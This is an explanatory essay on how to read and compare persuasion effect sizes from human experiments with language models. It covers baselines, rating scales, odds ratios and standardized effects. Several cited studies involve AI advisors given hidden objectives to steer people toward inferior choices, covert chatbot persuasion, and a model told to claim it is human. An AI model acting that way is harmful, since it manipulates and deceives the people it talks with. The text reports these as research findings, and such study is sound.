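# Comparing persuasion effect sizes across human-subject studies of language models

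## How an experiment turns a conversation into an effect size

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write arguments and hold conversations, and researchers have run experiments to test how much these change what people think and do. *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, by Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, surveys such experiments from January 2022 to October 2025. It defines persuasion as any deliberate attempt to change a person's attitudes, beliefs or behaviour in a chosen direction, and it excludes studies that score only the text without measuring a human response. The experiments include vaccination appeals, help with quitting smoking, arguments about carbon taxes, and chatbots that talk with voters before an election. The usual result is an effect size, which measures how much a treatment changed an outcome relative to a stated baseline.

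Published effect sizes run from about zero to more than 20 percentage points. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes a 2025 meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies) that found language models about as persuasive as humans on average. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters did. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) reports that a single openly persuasive chat shifted attitudes by the equivalent of 21 percentage points.

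These results can all be correct. The pooled difference and the 4.6-point lead are both the AI's effect minus the effect of human persuaders. The debaters moved people 8.3 points further than a neutral chat did, and adding the AI's 4.6-point lead gives an AI effect of about 13 points against a neutral chat. Kalla's 21-point effect is also relative to an ordinary chatbot, but it is a difference in the share of people who gave a particular answer to a yes/no question, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues measured movement on a rating scale. The models also differ, since the pooled studies date from 2023 to 2025 and the debaters' paper includes systems as recent as GPT-5.4.

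### From recruitment to the second rating

Most of these experiments share a design. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) used it with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom, recruited through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. Applicants first had to pass a short writing test. This kind of filter doesn't bias the comparison between groups, because it is applied before anyone is assigned to one, but it narrows the population to which the result applies.

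Each participant then read a statement of political opinion and rated their agreement with it from 0 to 100. For the first round, the researchers chose ten statements with moderate public support from opinion polls. If nearly everyone already agrees with a statement, the ratings have little room to rise, and even a very persuasive model will appear weak.

After the first rating, a computer randomly assigned participants to a persuasive conversation or a control group. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average in age, party, stubbornness and all other traits, including unmeasured ones. In the experiment with debaters, a custom platform assigned participants in real time and immediately connected each one to an AI or a human persuader.

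In the persuasive conversation, the model's instructions gave it a stance to argue for and a strategy to use. In each turn, the participant wrote a message and the model replied, and the conversation lasted two to ten turns. Participants could leave after two turns and still be paid, but conversations in *Levers* averaged seven turns and nine minutes.

The baseline condition is what the control group does while the treatment group is being persuaded, and it contributes as much to the effect size as the persuasion does. Hackenburg and colleagues compared the debaters' audience with participants who chatted with ChatGPT-4o about a neutral, non-political subject. Researchers call this an active control because these participants also chat with an AI, and only the subject differs. Changing the baseline changes what the effect size measures. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier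 Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) compared seven models with standard campaign advertisements and found that the models outperformed them. That result is relevant to a campaign choosing between the two, but a reader can't work out a chatbot's effect compared with nothing without also knowing the effect of the advertisements.

Finally, the participants who haven't dropped out rate the same statement again. Even a few dropouts can bias the result. If people who were annoyed by the AI quit mid-conversation, those who remain are more receptive, and the treatment group looks more persuaded than it was. In *Levers*, between 1.7% and 3.5% of participants dropped out after assignment, at rates that differed somewhat between conditions. *Levers* therefore repeated the analysis with each missing second rating replaced by the person's first rating, which assumes the conversation had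 no effect on those who left, and the main results held.

### The average treatment effect

Every participant has two possible second ratings, one after a persuasive conversation and one without it, and nobody can ever observe both. Call them $Y_i(1)$ and $Y_i(0)$ for person $i$. The average treatment effect is the mean of $Y_i(1) - Y_i(0)$ over all the people in the study. Random assignment makes the control group a fair stand-in for the ratings that the persuaded people would otherwise have given, so the difference between the group means estimates it:

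$$\text{ATE} = \bar{Y}_{\text{treatment}} - \bar{Y}_{\text{control}}$$

Hackenburg and colleagues define a persuasive effect this way in *Levers*, where it was 9.4 points in the average condition. The effect is an average over participants, so 9.4 points could mean that everyone moved by that much, or that a quarter of them moved nearly 38 points and the rest didn't move.

The formula does not include the first rating. The change between the first and second ratings does not measure persuasion alone, because people's answers also change for other reasons. Someone who meets an unfamiliar question twice in a quarter of an hour may have thought about it in between, or may have guessed what the researchers hope to see. People who gave an unusually high first answer by chance also tend to answer lower the second time. This is called regression to the mean, and it is strongest when a study admits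 only people with high first ratings. If a treatment group goes from 50 to 62 while a control group goes from 50 to 54 over the same interval, persuasion accounts for 8 of the treatment group's 12 points, since the control group rose by 4 without it.

A change within one group can be much larger than a difference between groups. *Just the Facts* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants discussed conspiracy beliefs with an AI. When the AI supplied relevant facts and counterarguments but had no explicit aim of persuading, belief fell by an average of 11.62 points. This condition differed by only 0.55 points (95% interval −3.73 to 4.88) from the standard dialogue, in which the AI did aim to persuade. The first number is a change over time within one group, and the second is a difference between two groups that both talked with a fact-supplying AI, so neither compares a dialogue with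 no dialogue. In a further condition, the AI had to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterargument, and the effect was much weaker. Those participants also talked with an AI and rated their belief twice, so the weaker effect is good evidence that drift between ratings does not explain the whole 11.62-point fall.

If a change score is a poor measure of the effect, why collect a first rating? Mainly for precision. Researchers usually estimate the effect with a regression of this form:

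$$Y_i = a + b\,T_i + c\,X_i + e_i$$

Here $Y_i$ is the second rating, $T_i$ is 1 for people in the treatment group and 0 for people in the control group, $X_i$ is the first rating, and $e_i$ is the unexplained remainder. The coefficient $b$ is the estimated average treatment effect. With random assignment, leaving out the first rating would not change $b$ on average, but $b$ would vary more from sample to sample. People disagree about politics far more than a short chat moves them, so most of the spread in second ratings comes from differences that existed before the chat, which the regression removes by including $X_i$.

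If first and second ratings correlate at $r$, adjusting for the first rating leaves a share $1 - r^2$ of the original variance. At $r = 0.8$ that is 36%, which cuts the standard error by 40%. With 500 people in each group and a standard deviation of 25 points, the unadjusted 95% interval around the effect is about ±3.1 points, too wide to reliably tell a true effect of 3 points from zero. The adjustment narrows it to about ±1.9 points. Without it, the researchers would need almost three times as many participants to get the same precision.

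Comparing the two groups' average changes from first to final rating also gives a valid estimate, because it subtracts out the control group's drift, but it is less efficient than the regression. When both ratings have the same variance, the variance of the change is $2(1-r)$ times that of a single rating. At $r = 0.8$ this is 40%, close to the regression's 36%. At $r = 0.4$ it is 120%, so ignoring the first rating would give a more precise estimate.

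In some experiments, people take part more than once, and two ratings from one person carry less information than ratings from two people. Hackenburg and colleagues collected 18,978 conversations from 6,923 people in their work on expert persuaders, and each debater or canvasser talked with many participants. Their model therefore includes a separate baseline level for every participant and every persuader, along with the first rating and the issue, so that the confidence intervals are not calculated as if repeated answers were independent evidence.

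### Points on a scale and shares of people

Studies report two different quantities as percentage points. The first, scale points, measures how far the average answer moves on a rating scale. The second, a share of people, is the percentage of participants who give a certain answer or take a certain action. If a hundred people all rate a policy at 45 out of 100 before a conversation and at 55 after it, the average rises by 10 scale points and all of them cross from opposition to support. If they all start at 20 and end at 30, the average still rises by 10 scale points, but nobody changes sides.

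The experiments with expert persuaders measured both quantities. On the rating scale, the AI's lead over the elite debaters was 4.6 points. Among participants who initially opposed the stance, 48% of those who talked with the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% for the various groups of human persuaders, a difference of 16.5 points. The second number is larger partly because it covers only initial opponents, who have more room to move, and partly because it counts people who ended up supporting the stance instead of averaging ratings. A newspaper could accurately report either number as the AI's advantage "in percentage points".

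In the same paper, participants received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to Save the Children after a chat with an AI or a professional canvasser. Those who talked to the AI gave an average of 14.7 pence (14.7 points) more per person than those who talked to the canvasser. The share of people who gave anything was only 6.0 percentage points higher, but this measure excludes the size of donations, which was also larger in the AI group.

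Some political studies instead report the share of people who moved in the desired direction by any amount. Noels and colleagues cite an experiment before the 2024 US presidential election in which nearly 20% of Trump supporters lowered their support after talking with a model. In that figure, a one-point drop counts the same as a fifty-point drop, and some people would have given a slightly lower second answer even after a conversation on an unrelated topic.

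The size of a scale point also depends on the length of the scale. On a scale from 1 to 7, one step covers a sixth of the range, or 16.7 points on a scale from 0 to 100. A shift of 0.36 points on the shorter scale therefore equals 6 points on the longer one. Kalla's openly persuasive chat also had an effect of 0.36, but measured in standard deviations rather than scale points.

### Odds ratios

When the outcome is a choice, some researchers report an odds ratio. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it fails to happen, and the ratio compares the odds in the two groups:

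$$\text{OR} = \frac{p_T/(1-p_T)}{p_C/(1-p_C)}$$

Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues used this measure in a 2026 experiment with 233 people, which Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes. Participants asked an AI advisor about a purchase or a personal problem. Some advisors had a hidden objective to promote an inferior option, and these multiplied the odds that people preferred such an option by roughly 5 to 8. The share of people who preferred one rose by up to 38 percentage points for the financial decisions and up to 20 for the emotional ones.

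An odds ratio of 5 means that the odds of choosing badly were five times as high, not that five times as many people chose badly. To find how many people the advisor swayed, we also need the share of the control group that chose badly. If half of the control group prefers an inferior option, the odds are 1 to 1. Multiplying them by 5 gives 5 to 1, or 83% of people, a rise of 33 points. Starting from 5%, the same ratio gives 21%, a rise of 16 points, and starting from 1% it gives 4.8%. The largest change that a ratio of 5 can produce is 38 points, from 31% to 69%.

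### Standardized effects and the choice of standard deviation

Reviewers who want to compare ratings on different scales often divide the effect by a standard deviation, the usual measure of how far answers spread around their mean. The result is Cohen's $d$:

$$d = \frac{\bar{Y}_T - \bar{Y}_C}{s}, \qquad s_{\text{pooled}} = \sqrt{\frac{(n_T-1)s_T^2 + (n_C-1)s_C^2}{n_T+n_C-2}}$$

In small samples $d$ runs slightly too large on average, and Hedges' $g$ corrects for this:

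$$g = d\left(1 - \frac{3}{4(n_T+n_C-2)-1}\right)$$

Hedges' correction for small samples reduces Cohen's d by about 4% when each group has ten people, but by only about 0.04% when each has a thousand. Cohen's d and the corrected value, Hedges' g, are therefore interchangeable for the large experiments on language models.

The choice of $s$ matters far more. Suppose a conversation raises the average rating by 8 points relative to the control group. The standard deviation of first ratings is 25 in both groups. The standard deviation of second ratings is 25 in the control group and 30 in the treatment group, where some people's ratings changed a lot and others' hardly at all. The two ratings correlate at 0.8, and the groups are the same size. A researcher can divide the 8 points by any of the following.

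| Standard deviation of | Value | Resulting $d$ |
|---|---|---|
| first ratings | 25.0 | 0.32 |
| second ratings, pooled | 27.6 | 0.29 |
| individual changes, pooled | 17.0 | 0.47 |

The changes have the smallest spread because each person's starting point cancels out. For one group, their standard deviation is $\sqrt{s_1^2 + s_2^2 - 2rs_1s_2}$, where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the standard deviations of the first and second ratings and $r$ is the correlation between them. This standard deviation shrinks as $r$ grows. If $r$ were 0.9 in this example, the last value of $d$ would rise to 0.65 because participants answered more consistently, even though the conversation persuaded them no further.

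The denominator changes with the sample too. *Just the Facts* reports a standardized effect of 0.57 for the fall of 11.62 points. This effect is labeled $d_{av}$, which by convention is the before-and-after change divided by the average of the two ratings' standard deviations, so the figures imply a standard deviation of about 20 points. In a more varied group with a standard deviation of 30, the same fall would give an effect of 0.39. Studies that recruit only believers, or only opponents of a policy, tend to have a narrower spread of ratings, so the same change produces a larger $d$.

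The method of standardizing can vary, even within a paper. The first of two experiments in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured attitudes as the standardized change from before the conversation to after it. By this measure, prompting the model to argue using information about the issue had an effect of 0.20 on support for a petition. A reader needs to know the standard deviation each effect was divided by to tell whether this one is about half the size of Kalla's 0.36.

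### From 0.36 standard deviations to a share of people

Kalla gives the effect of the openly persuasive chat in two forms: 0.36 standard deviations, and 21 percentage points on a yes/no policy question. Someone who has met only the standardized number might want to work out the other. The textbook route assumes that opinions follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and that a person answers yes when their opinion lies above some cut-off. Persuasion slides the whole curve towards yes without changing its shape. If $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below $z$, and $p$ is the share of yes answers without persuasion, the share after a shift of $d$ is:

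$$p' = \Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) + d\right)$$

Starting from an even split, a shift of 0.36 raises the yes share to $\Phi(0.36)$, about 64%, a gain of 14 points. The largest possible gain is also about 14 points, from 43% to 57%, when the shift is centered on the cut-off. Gains are smaller when the starting share is very low or very high, because fewer people are close to the cut-off. From a starting share of 10% the gain is 8 points, and from 2% it is less than 3.

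This method therefore cannot convert a $d$ of 0.36 into a gain of 21 points, and neither can two other common shortcuts. The first uses the logistic curve, which differs slightly in shape from the normal, and converts $d$ to an odds ratio by $\ln(\text{OR}) = \pi d/\sqrt{3}$. That gives an odds ratio of 1.92 and a gain of at most 16 points. The second multiplies $d$ by the standard deviation of the yes/no answer, $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which never exceeds 0.5, so the gain is at most 18 points.

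Kalla's abstract gives the equivalence without a formula, but a second pair of numbers in it helps narrow down how it was calculated. Attitudes shifted by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point, after eight weeks with a chatbot that argued covertly. That is about 29 percentage points per standard deviation, compared with 58 for the open conversation. No single multiplier fits both pairs, even if the 1 was rounded down from 1.4.

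Several things could produce a figure as high as 21. The researchers may have measured it directly, by asking the yes/no question as well as others. Answers to that question may have moved more than the overall attitude did, and the figure would then not be a conversion at all. Or opinions may not follow a bell curve around the cut-off. The covert chatbot argued against each participant's prior view, a design that starts everyone on the same side of the cut-off. If a normal curve is folded at the cut-off so that all the opinions lie on the opposing side, and everyone then shifts by 0.36 of the original standard deviation, about 28% of people cross. However, the folded curve is narrower, with a standard deviation only 0.60 times the original. If the 0.36 refers to that narrower spread, 17% cross.

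The same $d$ of 0.36 has now converted to 14, 16, 17, 18 and 28 points, under assumptions that are each defensible in some setting. No universal conversion from $d$ to a head count is possible because $d$ doesn't record how many people were near the cutoff, how widely ratings varied in the reference population, or whether everybody moved a little or a few people moved far. Researchers with the individual ratings can compute any of these units directly, but readers with only $d$ can at best put bounds on the answer, and only by assuming a shape for the distribution.

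The bounds hold only if the yes/no outcome comes from splitting the same opinion rating at a threshold. In the second experiment on political actions, Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation with an AI raised support for a petition by 0.15 standardized units. If ratings are normally distributed, a shift of that size would move at most 6% of people across any threshold, but the share who signed the petition rose by 19.7 percentage points. Signing is a separate outcome with its own causes, so no formula can derive the effect on signing from the effect on ratings.

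### Seven results side by side

The table gives each result in the unit its researchers chose, but two rows are comparable only if their baselines match as well as their units. For example, the 4.6 points over debaters and the 9.4 points in *Levers* are both on a scale from 0 to 100, but the 4.6 is the AI's advantage over skilled human persuaders. The 9.4 should instead be compared with the AI's advantage of about 13 points over a neutral chat. Even that comparison favours the newer experiment, because its AI persuaders all used the information-heavy strategy that had worked best in *Levers*, while the 9.4 is an average that includes weaker strategies and much smaller models.

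| Study | Baseline | Outcome | Delay | Sample | Unit | Headline number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalla, 2026 | unmodified chatbot | attitude to an economic policy | end of study | 3,160 people | standard deviations | 0.36 open chat; 0.034 covert |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026, debaters | elite human debaters | agreement with a UK policy stance | none | 1,030 debater conversations, plus AI conversations | scale points (0–100) | 4.6 |
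| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026, donations | professional canvassers | donation from a £1 bonus | none | 2,888 people, including controls | points of the bonus | 14.7 |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025, *Levers* | no persuasive conversation | agreement with a UK policy statement | none | 76,977 UK adults | scale points (0–100) | 9.4 |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026, political actions | neutral AI chat | signing a real petition | none | 9,950 responses from UK adults | share of people | 19.7 |
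| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026, political actions | neutral AI chat | support for the petition | none | 9,950 responses from UK adults | standardized units | 0.15 |
| Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2026, in Nonalgorithmic | neutral AI advisor | preference for an inferior option | none | 233 people | odds ratio | about 5 to 8 |

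## The baseline: what the AI is compared with

The same AI can have a larger or smaller effect size depending on what the comparison group does. Experiments on language models use at least seven baselines.

| The comparison group | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
| gets no message | everything the session with the AI did, including any effect of chatting as such |
| chats with an AI about a neutral subject | the persuasive content of the conversation |
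| watches an unrelated video | the persuasive conversation, plus any effect of chatting instead of watching |
| reads information cards slanted the same way as the AI | what the AI adds to one-sided information |
| reads a static persuasive message | what a conversation adds to a single text |
| hears from a lay human | the AI's lead over an ordinary person |
| hears from an expert human | the AI's lead over someone selected or trained to persuade |

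*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) uses both a no-message baseline and a human one. In the main experiment, 888 people took a ten-question quiz for money, some alone and others while chatting with a persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another participant. Each question had two possible answers, and the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right or the wrong one. Quiz takers chose the persuader's answer 67.5% of the time with Claude and 59.9% with a human.

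Each effect is the amount by which the percentage exceeds about 50%, the score of a persuader with no influence. Someone who gets 70% of the questions right alone would, without being influenced, agree with a truthful persuader 70% of the time and with a deceptive one 30% of the time, which averages to 50%. Compared with no persuader, Claude raised agreement by about 17.5 points and the humans by about 10, a difference of 7.6 points.

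A comparison group that watches an unrelated video spends time on a task but doesn't chat. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) used this baseline in an experiment with 5,198 people, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued that undocumented immigrants should qualify for cheaper in-state college tuition. The chat raised support for pro-immigration policies by 0.363 points on a five-point scale, or about 9 points on a scale from 0 to 100. If typing out one's views to an attentive partner softens them a little whatever the partner says, the 9 points include that softening, which a comparison with a neutral chat would have removed. The softening is probably small for a subject like immigration, but measuring it would take an experiment with both baselines.

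Comparing the AI with slanted information is a much stricter test. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave their comparison group cards that favoured one option, so their effects exclude whatever one-sided information achieves without a chatbot.

### One AI effect, five human baselines

Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments on expert persuaders show how much the baseline matters, because they compared AI systems with both a neutral chat and five groups of human persuaders. The conversations covered ten UK policy stances, and each rating was the average of three items on a scale from 0 to 100. Persuasive conversations lasted a median of six turns and 14 minutes.

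Study 1 had three groups of human persuaders. The random laypeople were a UK-representative sample of Prolific workers. The tournament winners came from roughly the top tenth of 1,154 workers who had competed over four rounds and 9,475 conversations. The elite debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four of them were world champions. The debaters voted for the stances they expected to argue best, and the other persuaders had to argue the stances that won the vote.

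For Study 2, 43 of the debaters returned for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. The tool let them chat with the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, see how persuasive each of their own conversations had been, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. The participants added in Study 3 were 19 canvassers from a UK fundraising firm, who had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

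| Persuaders | Pay | Preparation | Effect against neutral chat (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | £12 an hour; £10 bonus for the top 10% | none | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 tournament winners | £24 an hour, about £8 per conversation, prizes up to £1,000 | 4 days' notice, 3 hours' practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | £140 an hour, prizes up to £1,000 | 7 days' notice | 6.9 | 5.9 |
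| 56 elite debaters | £30 an hour, about £8.50 per conversation, prizes up to £1,000 | 21 days' notice, 8 hours' paid research, 1.5 hours' practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 coached debaters | £30 an hour, about £10 per conversation, prizes up to £1,000 | over both studies: 6 weeks' notice, 16 hours' paid preparation, 7 hours' practice | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In each of the first four rows, the human effect and the AI's lead add up to 12.8 or 12.9 points. The AI's effect is therefore about the same in each row, and its lead shrinks from 8.2 to 4.6 points only because the human persuaders get better. The AI is 2.7 times as persuasive as random laypeople and 1.6 times as persuasive as elite debaters.

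The 4.1-point gap for the coached debaters comes from a slightly different statistical model, which estimates the AI's effect separately in each study. In that model, the uncoached debaters trail the AI by 6.0 points rather than 4.6, so the gap narrowed by 1.9 points. The debaters' persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point (95% interval −0.5 to 2.5). About half of the narrowing therefore seems to come from a lower estimate for the AI in Study 2, and coaching may have helped by less than 1.9 points.

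In Studies 1 and 2, even the most persuasive individual had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, 4.0 below the AI's. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a separate effect for every persuader, counting coached debaters twice, which gave 318 estimates. Their method pulls each estimate towards the group average, which makes outliers rarer. When they reran the analysis without this adjustment, 3 of the 318 estimates were significantly above the AI's, compared with about 16 expected by chance if every persuader had been exactly as good as the AI.

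Comparing AIs by their leads over humans is unreliable unless the humans are the same. Suppose a weaker system moved people 10 points more than a neutral chat did. Its lead over the random laypeople would be 5.3 points, larger than the stronger AI's 4.6-point lead over the debaters, so ranking the two systems by their published leads would put the weaker one first. Converting an effect from one baseline to another requires a measurement of the gap between the two baselines, ideally from the same experiment, because that gap also varies with the issue, the audience and the rating scale.

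### A conversation or a single message

In *Levers*, Hackenburg and colleagues had some participants read a 200-word persuasive message instead of having a conversation. Conversations with GPT-4o moved people 2.94 points (41%) further than its message did. For GPT-4.5, the difference was 3.60 points (52%). These figures imply that the messages moved people by about 7 points and the conversations by a little over 10. An experiment that used the message as its baseline would therefore find an effect of about 3 points where other experiments would find about 10.

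Some of the extra 3 points could come from the amount of material rather than from interaction, since a seven-turn conversation gives a model room for far more than 200 words. A fairer test would give the comparison group a text as long as the conversation, or a transcript of someone else's conversation.

Two other survey experiments on political persuasion with language models, by Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), found no advantage for conversation. Neither conversations with a bot nor highly customised messages worked better than a single basic argument, according to Petrova (2026) in *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion*. The journal received Argyle and Busby's paper in June 2024, so the bots ran on older models than GPT-4.5, and these may have added less as a conversation continued.

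In *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?*, Havin and Kleinman (2025) assigned 200 Hebrew speakers to a live discussion on the messaging app Telegram or to written paragraphs, with either a human or a GPT-4 bot as the author. Participants changed 19.2% of their yes/no answers after chatting with the bot and 18.4% after reading its paragraphs. With human partners, they changed 23.6% after chatting and 21.2% after reading. None of the differences was significant, but with 50 people in each group the estimates are very imprecise; the 99.9% interval for the bot chat runs from 0.8% to 37.5%. A sample this small could easily miss an advantage like the one in *Levers*, so the large *Levers* samples are better evidence on this point, at least for the models tested there.

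### What makes a human baseline strong or weak

Researchers usually try first to motivate the human persuaders with money. Liu and colleagues argue that unmotivated persuaders may make the AI's advantage look larger than it is, so they paid theirs for every quiz taker who chose the assigned answer. Hackenburg and colleagues offered the debaters and tournament winners £15 per conversation, multiplied by their persuasive effect relative to the AI's. The hourly rate seems to matter less, since the canvassers earned almost six times as much per hour as the tournament winners and were about equally persuasive.

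Selecting better persuaders can also strengthen the human baseline, but the effect of selection is hard to isolate. The tournament winners moved people 2.5 points further than the random laypeople did, but they also had better pay and three hours of practice. When Hackenburg and colleagues pooled the groups, persuaders within a group differed little, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 points. The top tenth of a bell curve averages 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, so even a tournament that picked the best people perfectly would have added only about 1.2 points. Unless untrained laypeople vary much more than this, the rest of the 2.5-point difference came from incentives, practice or chance.

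The chat software also handicaps the human persuaders. Hackenburg and colleagues disabled copying and pasting, and their persuaders couldn't type while waiting for a reply. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that the interface may have slowed people who would otherwise paste in prepared answers. Speed evidently matters, since an AI limited to human length and pace only tied with the coached debaters. Text is also the AI's usual medium, whereas canvassers usually work face to face. The participants in these studies had never met the person writing to them, and a friend or family doctor might be more persuasive.

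The paste ban was meant to keep AI-generated text out of the conversations. For the same reason, Liu and colleagues told participants that they would be excluded for using web search or AI tools. Without such rules, some of the "human" persuaders would be passing on a chatbot's arguments, which would shrink the AI's measured lead. The experiments therefore measure the AI's lead over an unaided human, which is the right comparison for asking whether AI has overtaken human skill. But a campaign worker in 2026 can use a chatbot, so a campaign deciding whether to replace its staff would want to know the AI's lead over a human with AI tools, which is probably smaller.

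### Telling people who they are talking to

A participant who knows that the persuader is an AI may respond differently to exactly the same words. Let $A$ be the average final rating after a conversation with an AI and $H$ the average after one with a human, and let the subscript show what the researchers told participants. If everyone hears the truth, the AI's lead has two parts:

$$A_{\text{AI}} - H_{\text{human}} = (A_{\text{AI}} - A_{\text{human}}) + (A_{\text{human}} - H_{\text{human}})$$

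The first bracket is the effect of the label when the messages come from an AI in both cases. The second is the difference between the AI's messages and the human's when participants believe both come from a person.

*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments by Tomaino and Jung, published in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*, on how persuasion changes when people believe they are talking with an AI rather than a person. Participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or in the evening. A language model wrote all the replies and always argued against the participant's view, but some participants thought they were chatting with another participant. Those who thought they were talking with an AI argued back less and were persuaded more.

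The proposed explanation is that people enjoy changing someone's mind and see little point in trying with a machine whose position they think is fixed. Arguing back makes people come up with reasons for their own view, which strengthens it. Tomaino reports three results that fit this explanation. The AI's advantage shrank when the researchers told participants that the AI was open to persuasion, and when they gave participants the goal of persuading their partner. The advantage disappeared when the message was one-way. The effect of the label therefore depends on whether the baseline is a conversation or a static text.

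Weaker evidence points the same way. The magazine Reason describes debates with GPT-4 in which participants moved further towards their opponent's view when they believed the opponent was an AI. Participants guessed whether they faced an AI; the researchers did not assign those beliefs. They recognised an AI correctly in three out of four cases, so most of those who believed they faced an AI had also read an AI's arguments.

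Several experiments have found no effect of labelling the AI as a human. In the immigration experiment, Chen and colleagues had Claude identify itself as a human to some participants and as an AI to others. The difference in persuasion was 0.00 points on the five-point scale, with a standard error of 0.033, which rules out an effect much larger than 1.6 points on a scale from 0 to 100. *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* (Dolan, 2025) reports that the fall in belief did not depend on whether people saw the AI as a machine or a person.

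The topic may explain the disagreement. Few facts bear on the best time of day to exercise, so people may hold their opinion mainly because of their own counterarguments. On immigration or a conspiracy theory, evidence could matter more, whoever delivers it. This is a guess, which one experiment could test by varying the label on both kinds of topic.

Persuasion may depend more on whether people think the AI intends to persuade them than on whether they know it is an AI. Tormala and Lu, whose work Stanford University (2025) summarises, found that people were more receptive to opposing messages when told that an AI had written them, because they considered AI better informed, less biased and less intent on persuading. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, a 2026 disclosure experiment, labelling the chatbot as an AI changed its persuasive effect by 0.06 points (90% interval −1.97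 to 2.08), even though 97.8% of participants remembered the label. Participants may already have worked out that the chatbot was an AI. Disclosing its intent to persuade did reduce persuasion.

Hackenburg and colleagues neither told participants whether their partner was human nor asked them to guess, so the comparison is mostly between messages. The blinding is imperfect, however, because a 294-word reply that arrives within a second strongly suggests an AI. If Tomaino's effect extends to political issues, some of the AI's lead over the debaters could come from participants who correctly guessed that their partner was an AI and argued back less.

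### Is the human comparison the only one that matters for risk?

Chen and colleagues point out that without a comparison to human campaigning, it remains unclear whether language models are a new threat to democracy. One could go further and say that no other comparison matters, because societies have always had to cope with canvassers and advertisements, and a chatbot that is no more persuasive than these poses no new problem. A human baseline also has a practical advantage. Some participants may say they agree because they think the researchers want them to. If they do so equally after talking with an AI and with a human, the effect cancels out when the two groups are compared.

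But comparing an AI with a human doesn't show how much either one changes people's views. The immigration experiment also had a human persuader, a teacher who explained in a three-minute video why he supported the tuition policy. The video raised support by 0.349 points and the chatbot by 0.363, a difference that was not significant. Each raised the share of people who supported the policy by about 13 percentage points. "No more persuasive than a human" is an accurate summary of these results, but it would be equally accurate if neither had any effect.

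The right baseline for risk depends on what the AI's conversations replace. If a share $q$ of them replace a conversation with a human persuader who would have argued for the same side, and the rest replace nothing, the average net effect is

$$A - qH$$

where $A$ and $H$ are now the effects of the AI and the human against a neutral chat. With the canvassers' figures, $A$ is 12.8 and $H$ is 6.9. If every AI conversation replaces a canvasser's, the net effect is 5.9 points, the published lead. If only one in ten does, it is 12.1. And if the canvasser would have argued for the other side, replacing the conversation shifts opinion by nearly 20 points. Hackenburg and colleagues name the value of $q$, in effect, as an open question, since nobody has yet measured how often AI persuasion displaces other persuasion and how often it reaches people who would have heard nothing. Cheap conversations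 make a low value more likely, because a campaign that could never afford to send a canvasser to every voter might be able to afford a chatbot.

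## The topic and what people believed beforehand

Two experiments that use the same model, instructions and baseline can still find different effects because their topics differ. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) suggests that subject area may partly explain why results vary so much between studies. On some questions, most people already agree with the AI, know the arguments, or hold their view too firmly to reconsider it. Topics also differ in how much evidence there is and whether the AI is arguing for something true.

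### How researchers choose the issues

Hackenburg and colleagues took the ten stances for the first round of *Levers* from YouGov polls. They looked for moderate support, a range of policy areas, and a balance of liberal and conservative positions.

They assembled 697 more stances for the later rounds. They collected 611 topics from YouGov's website and had GPT-4o remove those that were irrelevant to British politics, too specific to Britain or about a named person, which left 384. They also listed 15 areas of political debate and had GPT-4o write six sub-topics for each area and four stances for each sub-topic, two liberal and two conservative, which added 360. The researchers then read all 744 and dropped any that were irrelevant, unclear, inappropriate or awkwardly worded. None of these filters removed stances that nearly everyone supports or opposes, so the larger set is probably closer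 to the range of things a campaign might argue about, though the first ten are better suited to detecting an effect.

The precision of an average effect also depends on the number of issues tested. If a model's effect varies between issues with a standard deviation of 3 points, the average over ten randomly chosen issues has a margin of error of about ±1.9 points, however many people take part, because another ten issues would have given a different average. With 697 issues, the margin is ±0.2. The confidence intervals in the experiments with debaters leave out this uncertainty because the statistical model treats the ten issues as fixed, so they apply to the AI's lead on those ten stances, not on British politics in general.

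In those experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's lead over human persuaders ranged from 3.0 points on one issue to 9.6 on another. Some of this spread is due to chance. The smallest lead was statistically significant, so its standard error was at most about 1.5 points. If all ten estimates had a standard error that large and the true lead was the same on every issue, the highest and lowest estimates would still differ by 4.7 points on average. The real differences between issues are therefore probably smaller than the published range.

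### How many people already agree

Conversations in *Levers* moved participants by 9.4 points on average, but moved those who initially disagreed by 15.2. If half the sample initially disagreed, the other half moved by an average of only 3.6 points.

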